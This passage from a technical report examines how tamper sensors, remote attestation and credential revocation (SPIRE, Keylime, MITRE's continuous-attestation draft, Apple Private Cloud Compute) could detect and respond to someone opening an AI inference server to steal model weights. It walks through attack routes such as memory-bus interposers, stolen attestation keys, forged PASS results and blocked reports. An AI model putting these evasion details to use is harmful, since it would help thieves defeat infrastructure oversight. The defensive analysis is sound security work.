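The private key $K$ that signs the lid reading must never pass through the DIMMs. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's attestation keys by watching the memory bus, so signing the reading in software inside a TEE could expose $K$ to the same attack. A separate security chip with its own internal memory avoids this.

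However, a separate chip makes it harder to prove that the lid reading and the processor's evidence come from the same machine. An intruder who controls the opened server's software could forward the challenge to an untouched server and return that server's lid reading. TEE.fail demonstrated a similar attack with an Nvidia attestation.

Using the same nonce for both chips does not prevent this, because the intruder can forward the nonce too. The verifier also needs a record of which security chip belongs with which processor. The operator can make that record when installing the server, preferably from the signed parts list that NIST's supply-chain project used.

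### Which steps exist

Engineers can already buy or specify most of the parts in the path. The remaining gaps are connecting the sensor to the root of trust and standardizing what its reading means.

| Step | Status | What exists or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Record the opening | Available in products | Some servers have lid switches; a battery-powered latch is an extra that buyers have to check for |
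| Root of trust reads the sensor | Available in security modules; missing as a standard server feature | Manufacturers can wire sensors to some chips, but no common rule requires it |
| Tamper counter | Building block available | A TPM can keep a counter that only goes up, but no standard links it to the lid |
| Fresh challenge and signature | Standardised and available | The Entity Attestation Token, SPDM and the TPM all support both |
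| Claim for the lid | Missing | No standard name or set of values |
| Verifier policy | General tools available | Each operator has to write its own rule for openings |
| Verdict to relying party | Standardised in general form | RFC 9334 defines the exchange but no response to a lid event |

A hardware security module can detect tampering, record it and respond to it within one small device. Thales' *Tamper Events* describes plug-in cards that lock after registering a chassis intrusion or their own removal. By default, a security officer has to clear the tamper condition before the card returns to normal, and until then it accepts only the commands needed to view its status or clear the condition. The card needs no remote verifier because it locks itself, but an AI server would need one because the services that have to reject it are on other machines.

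Large cloud operators have several of the necessary parts. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, last updated in May 2024, describes an architecture designed to work with the TPM, SPDM and Redfish. The architecture could in principle combine signed measurements with Redfish's lid status. Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* lists device attestation and tamper-detection signals for storage media as separate protections. Having both doesn't mean that a tamper signal enters the signed evidence.

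#### The missing claim

The Entity Attestation Token has claims for a device's identity, hardware model, software, location, restarts and debug status, but none for an opened case. Redfish has a "HardwareIntrusion" value that describes an opening, but the value has no signature of its own.

SPDM has a general measurement type for hardware configuration, which a manufacturer could use to report a reading from a lid sensor. The verifier would need the manufacturer's documentation to interpret that reading, just as it needs Nvidia's to interpret the debug-token bits of a ConnectX-9 card.

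A manufacturer can also add its own claim to an Entity Attestation Token. A verifier normally ignores claims it does not recognise, so it could approve a server whose token reports an open lid. Manufacturers and operators can avoid this by agreeing on a profile (a set of rules for using the token) that makes the claim mandatory. The Open Compute Project has a profile that makes the debug status claim mandatory.

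A useful claim would include the counter and have separate values for "open", "closed", a failed sensor, and a latch that has lost battery power. With only "open" and "closed", a manufacturer would have to report a dead sensor as either an intact case or an intrusion, and the verifier could not tell the failure from a real reading.

### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

Even a good claim helps little if the verifier checks it only when the server starts. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting and checking evidence throughout a program's life. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, developed the framework with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. It is a public review draft (version 0.9.6, May 2026) that specifies a design and is not evidence of deployment.

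The framework separates evidence into three layers.

| Layer | Examples of evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The TEE's signed report, firmware versions, start-up measurements, debug status | PASS, FAIL |
| Image | Fingerprints and signatures of the operating system, programs and model files | PASS, FAIL |
| Runtime | Changes to the operating system's core, new processes, network connections | PASS, ALERT, FAIL |

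A FAIL in any active layer makes the overall verdict FAIL and immediately revokes trust. An ALERT without a FAIL sends a warning but leaves access in place. A server with several protected GPUs needs a report from each one, and if the operator's policy requires GPU attestation, one failing GPU makes the whole server fail.

The framework places the appraiser, the service that compares evidence with expected values, inside the TEE or next to it. Checking the operating system's core may involve gigabytes of memory, which would be impractical to send across the network every minute. The raw evidence also stays private, because a publisher sends only the signed results to the organisation that decides on access, which MITRE calls the enterprise validator.

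#### Counters and silence

Each published result has a higher number than the one before. The validator rejects any result whose number is no higher than the last one it accepted, so an intruder cannot replay an old PASS. The signature covers the server's name, the verdict, the number and the time.

Missing messages also count as a failure. If a server stops sending evidence, the publisher issues a FAIL after two reporting intervals, the recommended limit. If the publisher stops sending messages, the validator applies its own time limit and then stops trusting the server. Petrie and Aarne proposed a similar "all OK" signal for enclosures.

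The reporting interval decides whether this is fast enough. Let $T$ be the interval, and suppose an intruder cuts off reporting at the moment of opening the server. The last report is then between zero and $T$ old, so the FAIL arrives between $T$ and $2T$ after the cut. To be sure of a FAIL within a three-minute attack, the operator needs

$$2T < 180\ \text{seconds}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T < 90\ \text{seconds}.$$

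Spina and colleagues recommend a default interval of 60 seconds for runtime evidence, which gives a FAIL within two minutes. With a five-minute interval, the FAIL could take ten minutes, by which time the intruder may have finished. These figures exclude the time other services take to withdraw credentials.

The framework also recommends checks on demand, for example during an incident or after a threat warning. A report of an opened lid would be a sensible reason for one, although MITRE doesn't give this example.

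#### What follows from leaving out physical attacks

MITRE's threat model leaves chip probing and other physical attacks to the cloud provider's own security controls. The platform evidence includes debug status but nothing about the server's case. This omission matters most when a server restarts.

Fitting an interposer between a DIMM and its slot generally requires switching the server off. The reports then stop, and the validator receives a FAIL within two intervals, even without a lid sensor. The intruder installs the interposer, closes the lid and turns the server back on. MITRE treats a restart as a new session, which inherits no trust and requires a complete new check. But the firmware and programs are unchanged and the debug ports are locked, so the server can pass every layer with the interposer in place and become eligible for new credentials.

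A tamper counter has to survive restarts and power cuts. MITRE's result counter resets after a restart, so the server would need to keep a separate tamper counter.

The rules against forged results also depend on the TEE remaining intact. The publisher's signing key comes from a TEE or a similarly protected environment. If that environment is on the opened server and the intruder extracts the key through the memory bus, the intruder can sign a PASS every minute, and the silence rule would never take effect.

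The counter could even help the thief. If the server's last result was number 5,000 and the thief sends a PASS numbered 1,000,000, the validator would reject the server's genuine results from 5,001 onwards, including a FAIL. MITRE's proposal to record results in a public, append-only log might expose the conflict, but only if the real server can still write to the log and someone compares its results with the thief's.

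Leaving physical security to the provider is reasonable for a customer who trusts a guarded data centre, but it fits less well with the rest of the document. Spina and colleagues include a malicious insider at the provider among their adversaries, and they intend the framework for edge and on-premises equipment as well as the cloud. An edge server in a shop or factory may have no cloud provider guarding it.

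#### Adding the lid to the framework

The lid reading would fit most naturally in the platform layer, next to debug status. That layer has no ALERT, so every opening, even for a planned repair, would produce a FAIL. The operator would have to move work off the server before the technician arrived. Putting the reading in the runtime layer would allow an ALERT, but the server would keep its credentials while its lid was off. The stricter platform layer seems better for a server with decrypted weights in memory.

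Who signs the evidence also matters. Spina and colleagues distinguish evidence that depends only on the chip maker's keys from evidence that also requires trust in a service run by the cloud provider or the hardware vendor. They expect end users who did not choose the provider to accept only the first kind. If the provider's service signs the lid reading, those users would have to disregard it, although they have the strongest reason to want it. A sensor wired to a chip with the chip maker's keys would better meet their needs, but someone would still have to vouch for the wiring.

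### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple operates the main documented AI service that combines a tamper switch with a certificate for each server. Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Unlike AMD, Intel and MITRE, Apple includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access in its threat model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system in 2024, describes this sequence:

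1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates the tamper switch.
2. When the server arrives at the data centre, several Apple teams check it again, using data from independent sources. An outside observer monitors the process.
3. Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a unique secret in the server's Secure Enclave, a security processor built into Apple's chips.
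4. A user's device sends data only to servers whose certificates it can validate and whose software appears in a public log.

In this sequence, the switch most clearly protects the server during shipping. The images record the server's condition when it left the factory, and the switch can reveal whether someone opened it before it arrived. A server that fails Apple's checks gets no certificate, so the user's device, as the relying party, refuses to send it data.

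The 2024 post does not explain what happens if the switch trips after Apple has issued the certificate. Apple could tell its load balancer to stop offering the server, but Apple designed the system so that users do not have to trust the load balancer. Apple could also revoke the certificate, but users' devices would then have to be notified. Or the server could erase its own keys. This would work without a network, but it would require a connection between the switch and the Secure Enclave, and the post does not describe one.

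For Apple's 2026 SOC 3 report, a public assurance report, EY audited how Apple issues certificates to servers and concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part in each issuing ceremony, and a server must pass five checks. Apple also commits to keeping a chain of custody for the hardware throughout its life. That commitment could cover a server being opened after its certificate is issued, but the report gives no procedure for withdrawing the certificate if that happens.

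The audit also provides limited evidence about physical security. Apple uses data centres run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC as well as its own, and EY did not test those companies' controls. Apple expects the companies to have measures such as cameras and electronic locks, and reviews their audit reports once a year.

Apple's Security Guide for the system may contain a rule for later openings, most likely in the chapters "Hardware Integrity" or "Anticipating Attacks", which appear on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. The post and the audit support only the conclusion that Apple checks for tampering before a server enters service and makes users' devices enforce the result. They do not establish that a later trip automatically removes the server's certificate.

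#### Limiting what one opened server can reveal

Apple does not rely entirely on detecting an intrusion. A device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, and the load balancer chooses the group without knowing who the user is. If every request goes to $k$ servers chosen evenly from a fleet of $N$, one compromised server can decrypt a share of

$$\frac{k}{N}$$

of the requests. With 10 servers per request and a fleet of 10,000, numbers chosen only for illustration, that is 0.1 percent. The intruder also cannot steer a particular person's requests to the compromised server.

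Restarts provide some further protection because each server creates new encryption keys for its data volume whenever it starts and doesn't keep the old ones. Someone who unplugs a server and opens it therefore finds no readable user data on that volume. Requests that arrive after the server returns to service are still at risk, which is why its certificate matters.

These measures protect users better than they protect model weights. A single server may hold a complete copy of a model, so spreading requests over thousands of servers does not reduce how much of the model a thief can take from one of them.

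#### The expansion to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run the service in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes this as the first use of third-party data centres under the system's privacy commitments. The servers there use different hardware. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists Intel TDX, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with Confidential Computing, and Google's Titan chip, which is the root of trust for the start-up process and the hardware platform.

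This change makes physical access more important. Apple's Mac chips have main memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no DIMM slot for an interposer. Intel's server processors normally use separate DIMMs, and both TEE.fail and DDRop broke TDX through them.

Apple has added two protections, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*. It keeps its own append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. For any component that could leak user data, it also requires software attestation to depend on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

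The second rule helps against a stolen key, because an intruder who extracted Intel's attestation key could sign TDX evidence but would still need a valid signature from another vendor's root of trust. The ledger could help expose a machine outside the fleet that claims to be part of it.

Neither protection necessarily detects an interposer in a genuine server, because the listed components would all still be present and both roots of trust could produce valid signatures for unchanged firmware. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla do not mention chassis sensors. InfoQ reports that Apple plans to update its Security Guide later in 2026, which could clarify how the company responds when someone opens a server chassis in a building it does not run.

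A hardware ledger would be a good place to keep the approved tamper counter for each server. Google's staff could still repair a server, but it would remain excluded until Apple accepted the new counter value. Because the ledger is append-only, nobody could remove a recorded approval without detection.

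## Revoking a workload's identity after a tamper event

When a verifier rejects the inference server, the server's existing credentials remain valid until they expire or other services stop accepting them. The exposure window therefore depends on how long each credential lasts and how often other services check it.

### How SPIRE issues an identity

SPIRE is open-source software that issues SPIFFE identities. A central SPIRE server signs them, and a program called an agent runs on every machine that needs them. On the inference server, the process in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* would be:

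1. An administrator registers the inference program with the SPIRE server. The registration entry links an identity to a set of properties, called selectors, such as the user account that runs the program.
2. The agent proves which machine it is running on. This is node attestation, and on a physical server the proof can be a private key in the TPM.
3. The SPIRE server gives the agent an SVID of its own.
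4. The agent uses this SVID to fetch the registration entries for its machine. It then requests an SVID for each entry and stores them all.
5. The inference program asks the agent for its identity. The agent finds out from the operating system which process is asking, compares it with the selectors and hands over the matching SVID.
6. The agent renews each SVID before it expires, by default when half its lifetime has passed.

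The agent holds SVIDs for all the registered programs on its machine before they request them, and only the agent checks which program is making a request. An intruder who controls the agent could probably collect every SVID it holds. A tamper event should therefore trigger the revocation of all the identities on the server, including those of minor programs such as log collectors.

SPIRE's built-in node attestation methods accept proofs such as cloud identity documents, existing certificates and TPM keys. None evaluates evidence from a TEE or a lid sensor, and Spina and colleagues point out that SPIRE's own checks do not meet their framework's requirements. An operator would have to write a SPIRE plugin that consults the verifier, or run a separate service that passes the verifier's decisions to SPIRE.

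Where the SPIRE agent keeps its private key is particularly important if someone opens the server while it is off. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, the agent can keep the key on disk or only in memory. An agent that keeps it only in memory has to attest again after every restart, but one that keeps it on disk may be able to resume its old identity if its SVID has not expired. In that case, an intruder who fitted an interposer in 15 minutes could restart the server without triggering a new node attestation.

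### The credentials that a tamper event affects

The inference server depends on several credentials from different issuers. The SPIRE lifetimes in this table are the defaults in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

| Credential | What it allows | Issuer | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | Vouches for the key that signs the server's evidence | Manufacturer or owner | Usually years |
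| Node identity (the agent's SVID) | Lets the agent request SVIDs for programs | SPIRE server | 1 hour |
| Workload SVID, as an X.509 certificate | Identifies the program when it opens a connection | SPIRE server | 1 hour |
| Access token, such as an SVID in JWT format | Identifies the program in each request | SPIRE server or another service | 5 minutes for a JWT-SVID |
| Key-service permission | Lets a named identity fetch the key to the weights | Owner of the key service | Until someone changes it |

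An X.509 certificate is useful only with its private key, but anyone who copies a JWT can use it until it expires, which is a good reason for the JWT's shorter lifetime.

If the operator cancels only the program's SVID, the agent can request a new one, but if the operator cancels only the device certificate, the SVID still works until it expires. An administrator who sets a 180-second lifetime for only the inference program's SVID may also overlook that the agent's own SVID still lasts an hour. The SPIRE server therefore has to check the latest verdict every time the agent requests a new SVID.

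### Letting the SVID expire

The simplest way to withdraw an SVID is to stop renewing it. The SPIRE server, or a service that controls it, refuses the next renewal request, and every service that checks expiry dates rejects the old SVID once it expires, without needing to be notified.

Spina and colleagues recommend that an SVID last no longer than two to three attestation intervals, which is 120 to 180 seconds if the interval is 60 seconds. An operator who needs longer lifetimes should document the resulting exposure window and compensate with more monitoring or faster revocation.

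#### The exposure window

Let $D$ be the time from the tamper event to the FAIL verdict, and $L$ the lifetime of an SVID. In the worst case, the agent renews the SVID just before the verdict arrives, so the exposure window is

$$W = D + L.$$

Suppose the interval is 60 seconds, SVIDs last 180 seconds and the server sends a good report at 12:00:00. Someone opens it a moment later. The agent renews the SVID just before 12:01:00, when the next report produces a FAIL. The SVID expires just before 12:04:00, so the window is up to 240 seconds.

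If the intruder also blocks the reports, the FAIL comes only when MITRE's silence rule triggers, which takes 120 seconds at this interval. The agent can renew the SVID just before 12:02:00, and that SVID expires just before 12:05:00, so the window is up to 300 seconds. This requires the intruder to block the reports while leaving the connection to the SPIRE server open. If someone unplugs the network cable, renewals stop as well, and the last SVID expires within 180 seconds.

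| SVID lifetime | Event reported at the next interval | Reporter falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 180 seconds | 240 seconds |
| 180 seconds | 240 seconds | 300 seconds |
| 5 minutes (SPIRE's default for JWT) | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 hour (SPIRE's default for X.509) | 61 minutes | 62 minutes |

These figures exclude the time to deliver the verdict to the SPIRE server and any difference between the machines' clocks. They are also upper limits, because with ordinary renewal at half the lifetime, a 180-second SVID has between 90 and 180 seconds left when the FAIL arrives.

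SPIRE's X.509 SVIDs last one hour by default, which is 20 times MITRE's three-minute upper limit for a 60-second interval. Faster detection would hardly help an operator who keeps this default, because an SVID could stay valid for an hour even if the FAIL were instant.

A 180-second SVID lifetime is still too long for the three-minute attack described earlier. If SVIDs last $k$ intervals of length $T$, the window after a silent failure is $(k+2)T$. To keep this window below 180 seconds, $T$ must be less than 36 seconds for $k=3$ or 45 seconds for $k=2$.

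The calculation also assumes that the SVID is the last credential to expire. Suppose the program can exchange its SVID for a storage service's access token that lasts an hour. If it does so just before the SVID expires, the window grows from 240 seconds to 64 minutes. The operator therefore has to shorten these tokens' lifetimes too, or have the storage service revoke them.

#### The cost of short lifetimes

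Short SVID lifetimes make healthy servers more dependent on the SPIRE server. An agent renews a 180-second SVID when 90 seconds remain. If the SPIRE server fails at that moment and stays down for more than 90 seconds, the inference program loses its identity even though nobody has tampered with the machine.

SPIRE's retry settings can prolong the interruption. An agent normally contacts the SPIRE server every five seconds, but after each failure it waits about 1.5 times as long, up to four minutes. If the SPIRE server is down for 110 seconds, the agent may not reach it until about 160 seconds after the failure began. By then, an SVID that had 90 seconds left when the failure began has been invalid for over a minute. An operator using short-lived SVIDs should lower the maximum wait, and SPIFFE gives 30 seconds as an example.

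SPIRE has an option for surviving longer outages that keeps at least 24 hours of validity in reserve. Renewal needs another 12 hours, so the SVIDs have to last at least 36 hours. An operator who uses this option cannot also rely on SVIDs expiring within a few minutes of a tamper event.

Short-lived SVIDs also require more signing. Renewing 10,000 SVIDs every 90 seconds takes about 111 signatures per second, compared with fewer than six at SPIRE's default lifetime.

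### Revocation lists and status checks

As APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains, an issuer revokes an SVID by adding an entry to a signed certificate revocation list. This entry is the only record of the revocation, because the issuer cannot change a certificate it has already handed out, so the key service must fetch the list and check it before accepting the inference server's SVID. Revocation is also permanent, so if the tamper event turns out to be an ordinary repair, the server needs a new certificate.

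A service can instead ask the issuer about a single certificate, using a protocol called OCSP. With both methods, the service must decide what to do if no answer arrives. Web browsers have traditionally accepted the certificate anyway, which engineers call soft-fail. Entrust's *Short lived certificates finally approved* (2023) cites Adam Langley's comparison of soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Under soft-fail, someone who can block the status check can make a revoked certificate work again.

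The key service could refuse every SVID whose status it can't confirm. That closes the gap, but it also locks out every healthy server if the list becomes unavailable. As a compromise, the key service could accept a stored list up to a fixed age. If it requires a list no more than 30 seconds old, and the issuer updates the list as soon as a FAIL arrives, the window for the inference server is up to 90 seconds, or 150 seconds after a silent failure. Both figures are well below those for a 180-second SVID that is left to expire.

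Software support for revocation is less reliable than you would expect from these numbers. Smallstep's *Passive Revocation* warns that many programming languages' standard encryption libraries probably accept revoked certificates. Smallstep sells certificate software and favours short-lived certificates, but an operator can test the claim by revoking a certificate and trying to use it.

SPIFFE's documentation for the SPIRE server lists no command for revoking a single SVID. MITRE's framework has SPIRE issue, renew or revoke SVIDs, but the framework's table gives non-renewal as the result of a FAIL. Teleport, another SPIFFE-compatible product, does offer revocation. According to its *Workload Identity Revocations*, it signs a revocation list and sends it to programs through the same local interface that delivers their SVIDs. Programs ignore the list unless their developers have added support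 for it.

SPIRE can revoke one of its own signing keys. Services then reject every SVID signed with that key, including those of healthy servers, so administrators have to introduce a new key before revoking the old one. Revoking a signing key would be far too broad a response to one opened inference server, but it is appropriate if someone opens the machine that runs the SPIRE server and may have copied the key.

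### Banning the agent

The most direct way to respond to an opened server in SPIRE is to ban its agent. According to the SPIRE project's documentation on pkg.go.dev, a banned agent can't attest again until an administrator lifts the ban. Deleting an agent, which SPIRE's command line calls evicting it, removes the agent's record but lets it attest again.

Eviction is a poor response to a tamper event because an opened server whose TPM key still works could reconnect within seconds. An evicted agent once had to restart before it could reconnect, but Dumitru, a SPIRE contributor, wrote a change that lets it attest again while running. The change was meant to avoid interruptions and is useful for fixing a faulty record.

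A ban takes effect quickly for new requests because, by default, the SPIRE server does not rely on stored copies of agents' records, and the agent normally contacts the server every five seconds. The ban prevents the agent from renewing SVIDs but does not cancel those it has already received. With SPIRE's default SVID lifetime, the inference program could still identify itself for up to an hour after the ban.

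Banning an agent requires local access to the SPIRE server or an administrator's SVID, so a service that bans agents automatically needs one of the two. While the SPIRE server is offline, nobody can record a ban, but the agent can't renew anything either. The service has to resend the ban before the server resumes renewals.

Deleting an agent lifts its ban, so a clean-up script that deletes failed agents could accidentally readmit an opened server. A ban also applies to only one agent identity, which SPIRE assigns during node attestation. If the same machine can attest by another method, such as a one-time join token, it may receive a different identity, so the operator should block those methods for the opened machine.

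Deleting the inference program's registration entry is another option, but several servers may share one entry. Deleting it to stop the opened server could also stop every healthy server that runs the same program.

### Keylime's revocation notices

Keylime is open-source software that repeatedly checks machines through their TPMs and can send a notice when a machine fails a check. Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* documents it for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, including automatic actions after a failed check. Keylime is therefore one of the few parts of the revocation chain that an operator can install as a supported product.

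According to Keylime's *Configuration*, the verifier checks each machine every two seconds by default, so a machine that answers with bad evidence should fail within seconds. If an intruder silently discards the requests, detection could take more than five minutes, because the verifier retries up to five times and waits as long as 60 seconds for each answer.

The notices go to the Keylime agents on other machines because, as Keylime's *Secure Payloads* explains, a machine that has failed its check might ignore an instruction to shut itself out. Each healthy machine can run a script that revokes the failed machine's certificate or blocks its network traffic. A healthy machine that is offline when the notice arrives may continue to accept the failed one, so it should fetch the current list of failed machines when it reconnects.

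Keylime can also send notices to a web address (a webhook), where a small service could ban the machine's SPIRE agent. This address is empty by default, so installing Keylime and SPIRE side by side does not connect them. Sasaki's *Use TLS on revocation notification webhook* changed which certificates Keylime accepts when it checks the receiver's identity. Keylime retries a failed delivery only a limited number of times, so a receiver that is down through all the retries can miss the notice.

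Keylime would need two additions for the inference server. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the software supports only TPM evidence, so another verifier has to check the TEE. At start-up, firmware could record an opened lid in a TPM register, which Keylime can read. But Keylime's default policy accepts all start-up measurements, so the operator would have to write a rule that rejects measurements showing an opened lid.

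### Shared security signals

An operator may also need to inform other companies' services. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online sign-in, has a Shared Signals Framework for this purpose. One service sends another a signed message about a security event, such as a cancelled session or a device that no longer complies with policy, and the receiving service decides how to respond.

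After a FAIL for the inference server, the operator's verifier could send such a message to an outside storage provider. The framework has no event type for an opened server case, so the two companies would have to agree on a more general one, such as a change in device compliance. They would also have to agree on how to name the workload, since the framework was designed mainly around users and their devices.

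A message can arrive within seconds if the sender pushes it. The framework also allows receivers to poll for messages at intervals, which can lengthen the window by as much as one interval. If the storage provider's receiver is offline, the provider continues to accept the old credential until the message arrives or the credential expires. Short credential lifetimes are therefore still useful as a fallback.

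### Refusing to release the key

The key service can refuse to give keys to an opened server. Spina and colleagues recommend releasing keys only after a PASS and revoking them after a FAIL. If the key service checks the current verdict itself, new requests no longer depend on the SVID's remaining lifetime. An opened server can then obtain another key only during the detection time, which is up to 60 seconds for a reported event or 120 seconds for silence, plus the delivery time.

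The inference program can keep answering users after the key service refuses it, because it fetched the key to the weights once, at startup, and keeps the decrypted weights in memory. The refusal does stop it from loading the weights again after a restart, which protects the model if someone switched the server off to fit an interposer. Spina and colleagues expect a workload without its keys to become inert, which is true of a program that has to request a key each time it opens a user's file.

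If the key service is offline, no server can obtain a key, but those already running are unaffected. A failure between the verifier and the key service is harder to handle because the key service would still hold the last PASS for the inference server. It has to stop accepting that PASS after a set time, or an intruder could preserve the server's access by blocking the FAIL.

The methods can now be compared by how long a credential remains usable after the verifier has reached a FAIL.

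| Method | Who must act | Time after the FAIL | If that party is offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-renewal | SPIRE server | Up to the SVID's full lifetime | SVIDs still expire, but healthy servers lose theirs too |
| Revocation list or status check | The issuer, and every service that accepts SVIDs | Until the next update or check | A soft-fail service accepts the revoked SVID |
| Banning the agent | An administrator or a service with the same powers | Seconds for new SVIDs; no change for existing ones | The ban has to wait, but so do renewals |
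| Keylime notice | Healthy machines or a webhook receiver | Seconds, plus the time their scripts take | The receiver may miss the notice |
| Shared signals | Each service that receives the message | Seconds if pushed | The service accepts the credential until the message arrives or the credential expires |
| Refusing key release | Key service | Immediate for new requests | No server gets a key |

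A sensible combination for the inference server is short-lived SVIDs, a ban, and a key service that checks the verdict. The ban stops the server from getting new SVIDs, the short lifetime limits how long existing ones remain valid, and the key service protects the most valuable secret without waiting for the ban or for SVIDs to expire. Operators can assemble this from existing software, but they would have to build the connection from the lid sensor to the verdict themselves.

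### What revocation cannot undo

#### Open connections

A service normally checks an SVID when a connection opens, so the connection can stay open for hours after the SVID expires or is revoked. NHIMG, a trade publisher on machine identities, warns that another service may also keep trusting a stored session. Encryption protocols often let a client resume such a session without presenting its certificate again.

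When the services on the other end learn of the FAIL, they therefore have to close the inference server's connections and delete its stored sessions. They can also set a maximum age for every connection as a fallback. With a maximum of ten minutes, the 240-second window grows to 14 minutes if nobody closes the connection sooner.

#### Keys and weights in memory

Removing keys and weights from the opened server requires erasing its memory or cutting its power. The inference program could erase them on command, but an intruder who controls the operating system could stop the program before the command arrives. A circuit that erases keys when the sensor trips, like those in hardware security modules, does not depend on the program.

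Cutting the power works even if the server's software is compromised or unresponsive. Ordinary memory loses its contents within seconds or minutes, though cooling slows this. The processor also loses the key it used to encrypt a TEE's memory, so any TEE data that survives in the DIMMs stays encrypted. Switching off the rack outlet is preferable to using the BMC, which an intruder may control. Cutting the power also interrupts every user of the server and destroys evidence in memory that investigators might want.

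It also leaves the intruder with an unpowered machine, which they need to fit an interposer. The operator should therefore ban the agent and block the release of keys before the server can start again.

#### Data that has already left

Revocation cannot recover data that an intruder has already copied. If the intruder has taken the decrypted weights, changing the encryption key on the operator's files does not affect the stolen copy. Changing the key does help if the intruder copied only the key and has not yet obtained the encrypted file. The operator also has to replace every password and access key that was in the server's memory, since other services will otherwise continue to accept them. Users' prompts cannot be replaced, so the company has to treat them as disclosed.

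#### A stolen attestation key

If an intruder has extracted the processor's attestation key, cancelling the SVID only helps temporarily, because the intruder can use the key to obtain a new SVID from another machine. The verifier also has to reject the key, and the issuer of the key's device certificate should revoke that certificate so that other companies' verifiers reject the key too.

The operator can add the chip to its own verifier's blocklist immediately, but only the issuer can add a certificate to the official revocation list. For AMD processors, the issuer is AMD. Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration*, a manual for commercial attestation software, describes a verifier that downloads AMD's list by default, limits the age of a stored copy and lets an administrator suspend the check for a fixed period. During a suspension, the verifier could accept a certificate that AMD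 had already revoked.

If SPIRE also requires proof from the server's TPM (a second root of trust), a thief with only the processor's key cannot complete node attestation from another building. This works only if the verifier has a record of which TPM belongs with which processor.

Spina and colleagues recommend redeploying a failed workload and making the replacement pass a complete check. If the operator redeploys the inference program on the same opened server, the replacement would use the same processor key, which may have been stolen, and might run beside an interposer that is still in place. The operator should run the new copy on another server until someone has inspected the old one. If the inspection suggests that the key may have leaked, the operator should keep the old processor on the blocklist.

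## False alarms and missed intrusions

Revoking the inference server's credentials makes sense only if the tamper event behind the verdict was real. A false alarm occurs when a sensor trips without any hostile access, and a missed intrusion occurs when someone gets into the server and no alarm reaches the verifier.

Nobody appears to have published a measured false-alarm rate or detection rate for a server's lid switch. Server makers publish troubleshooting advice that describes what sets off their sensors, but not how often each cause occurs. The nearest thing to a measured detection rate for a whole server case comes from the radio experiment by Staat and colleagues.

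### What trips a sensor without an intruder

#### Authorised repair

Ordinary repair is probably the most common cause of false alarms, because a lid switch detects that the lid has moved but not who moved it. *Chassis intrusion feature*, a post on a forum for users of Nutanix servers, explains that the alert appears when someone opens a machine to replace a part. The machine has no reset button, so clearing the alert requires an administrator's credentials.

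HPE describes similar behaviour in an advisory on three of its storage systems, which log every removal of the cover, whether the power is on or off. Closing the cover turns off the amber warning light, but the log entry keeps its warning colour until someone marks it as repaired. That mark proves only that a user with BMC access clicked a button, so a verifier should not treat it as evidence of a repair.

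#### Covers, switches and cables

A poorly seated cover can trip the intrusion switch when nobody is near the server. Lenovo's *Intrusion switch replacement* states that the switch logs an event when the cover is not properly installed. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article last revised in November 2025, warns that a "chassis open" message can be a false positive. The article applies to many Dell servers, including the XE line, which contains the company's large GPU machines.

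Dell's remedy is to turn the server off, reseat the cover and front bezel, and then open the case to reseat the switch's cable. On some models the switch is on a riser (a board that holds expansion cards), so the technician must also reseat the riser and every card in it. Investigating a false alarm can therefore take the server out of service and give someone a reason to handle its internal parts.

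Owners do not always think the repair is worthwhile. Virtual_D (2011) asked on Dell's forum, in *R710 Intrusion Detection Alarm*, how to silence the alarm on two servers with secure covers. Virtual_D suspected a broken plastic plunger but did not want to replace a working riser card to fix it.

#### Vibration and shipping

Makers of hardware security modules plan for vibration, but there seems to be no publicly documented case of it tripping an AI server's lid switch.

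Consumer graphics cards provide a minor example of a false alarm from a position sensor. ASUS added a check to its graphics-card software that warned users when a heavy card tilted too far. According to Engadget's *ASUS adds, then removes, the ability to detect sagging*, some users reported warnings about cards they believed were level, and a later release removed the check. ASUS did not answer Engadget's questions, so the reason for the removal is unconfirmed.

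Shipping exposes a sensor to harsher conditions than normal service does. As Staat and colleagues point out, a manufacturer that arms a radio sensor at the factory has to set its threshold to tolerate the heat, cold, humidity and shocks of the journey. A threshold loose enough to avoid false alarms in transit may then miss small changes in the data centre. Inspecting the server after delivery and then recording a new reference would allow a tighter threshold. Thales' *Tamper Protection* makes the customer responsible for keeping a security module within its limits for temperature, humidity, dust, vibration and shock throughout its working life.

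#### Batteries, power and firmware

A worn-out latch battery can cause a false alarm because it looks the same as a removed one. In the design in the *Intrusion Detection Guide*, a slow rise in the standby voltage or a wrongly fitted resistor can also briefly look like a missing battery. If the pulse that resets the intrusion latch is too short, the latch stays set and the server reports the same opening at every start.

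Firmware and monitoring software can also report openings that never happened. NetApp's *iDRAC reports alert "The chassis is open while the power is off"* describes a storage machine that sends this alert every 14 days at about the same time, although it is switched on and healthy. The regular timing suggests a scheduled task more than a loose lid, but the cause is not public. Dell's troubleshooting steps for intrusion errors include updating the server's firmware.

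A few servers with a recurring fault can account for most of a fleet's false alarms. If five servers in a fleet of 10,000 each raise a false alarm every 14 days, together they produce about 11 a month.

### False trips of hardware security modules

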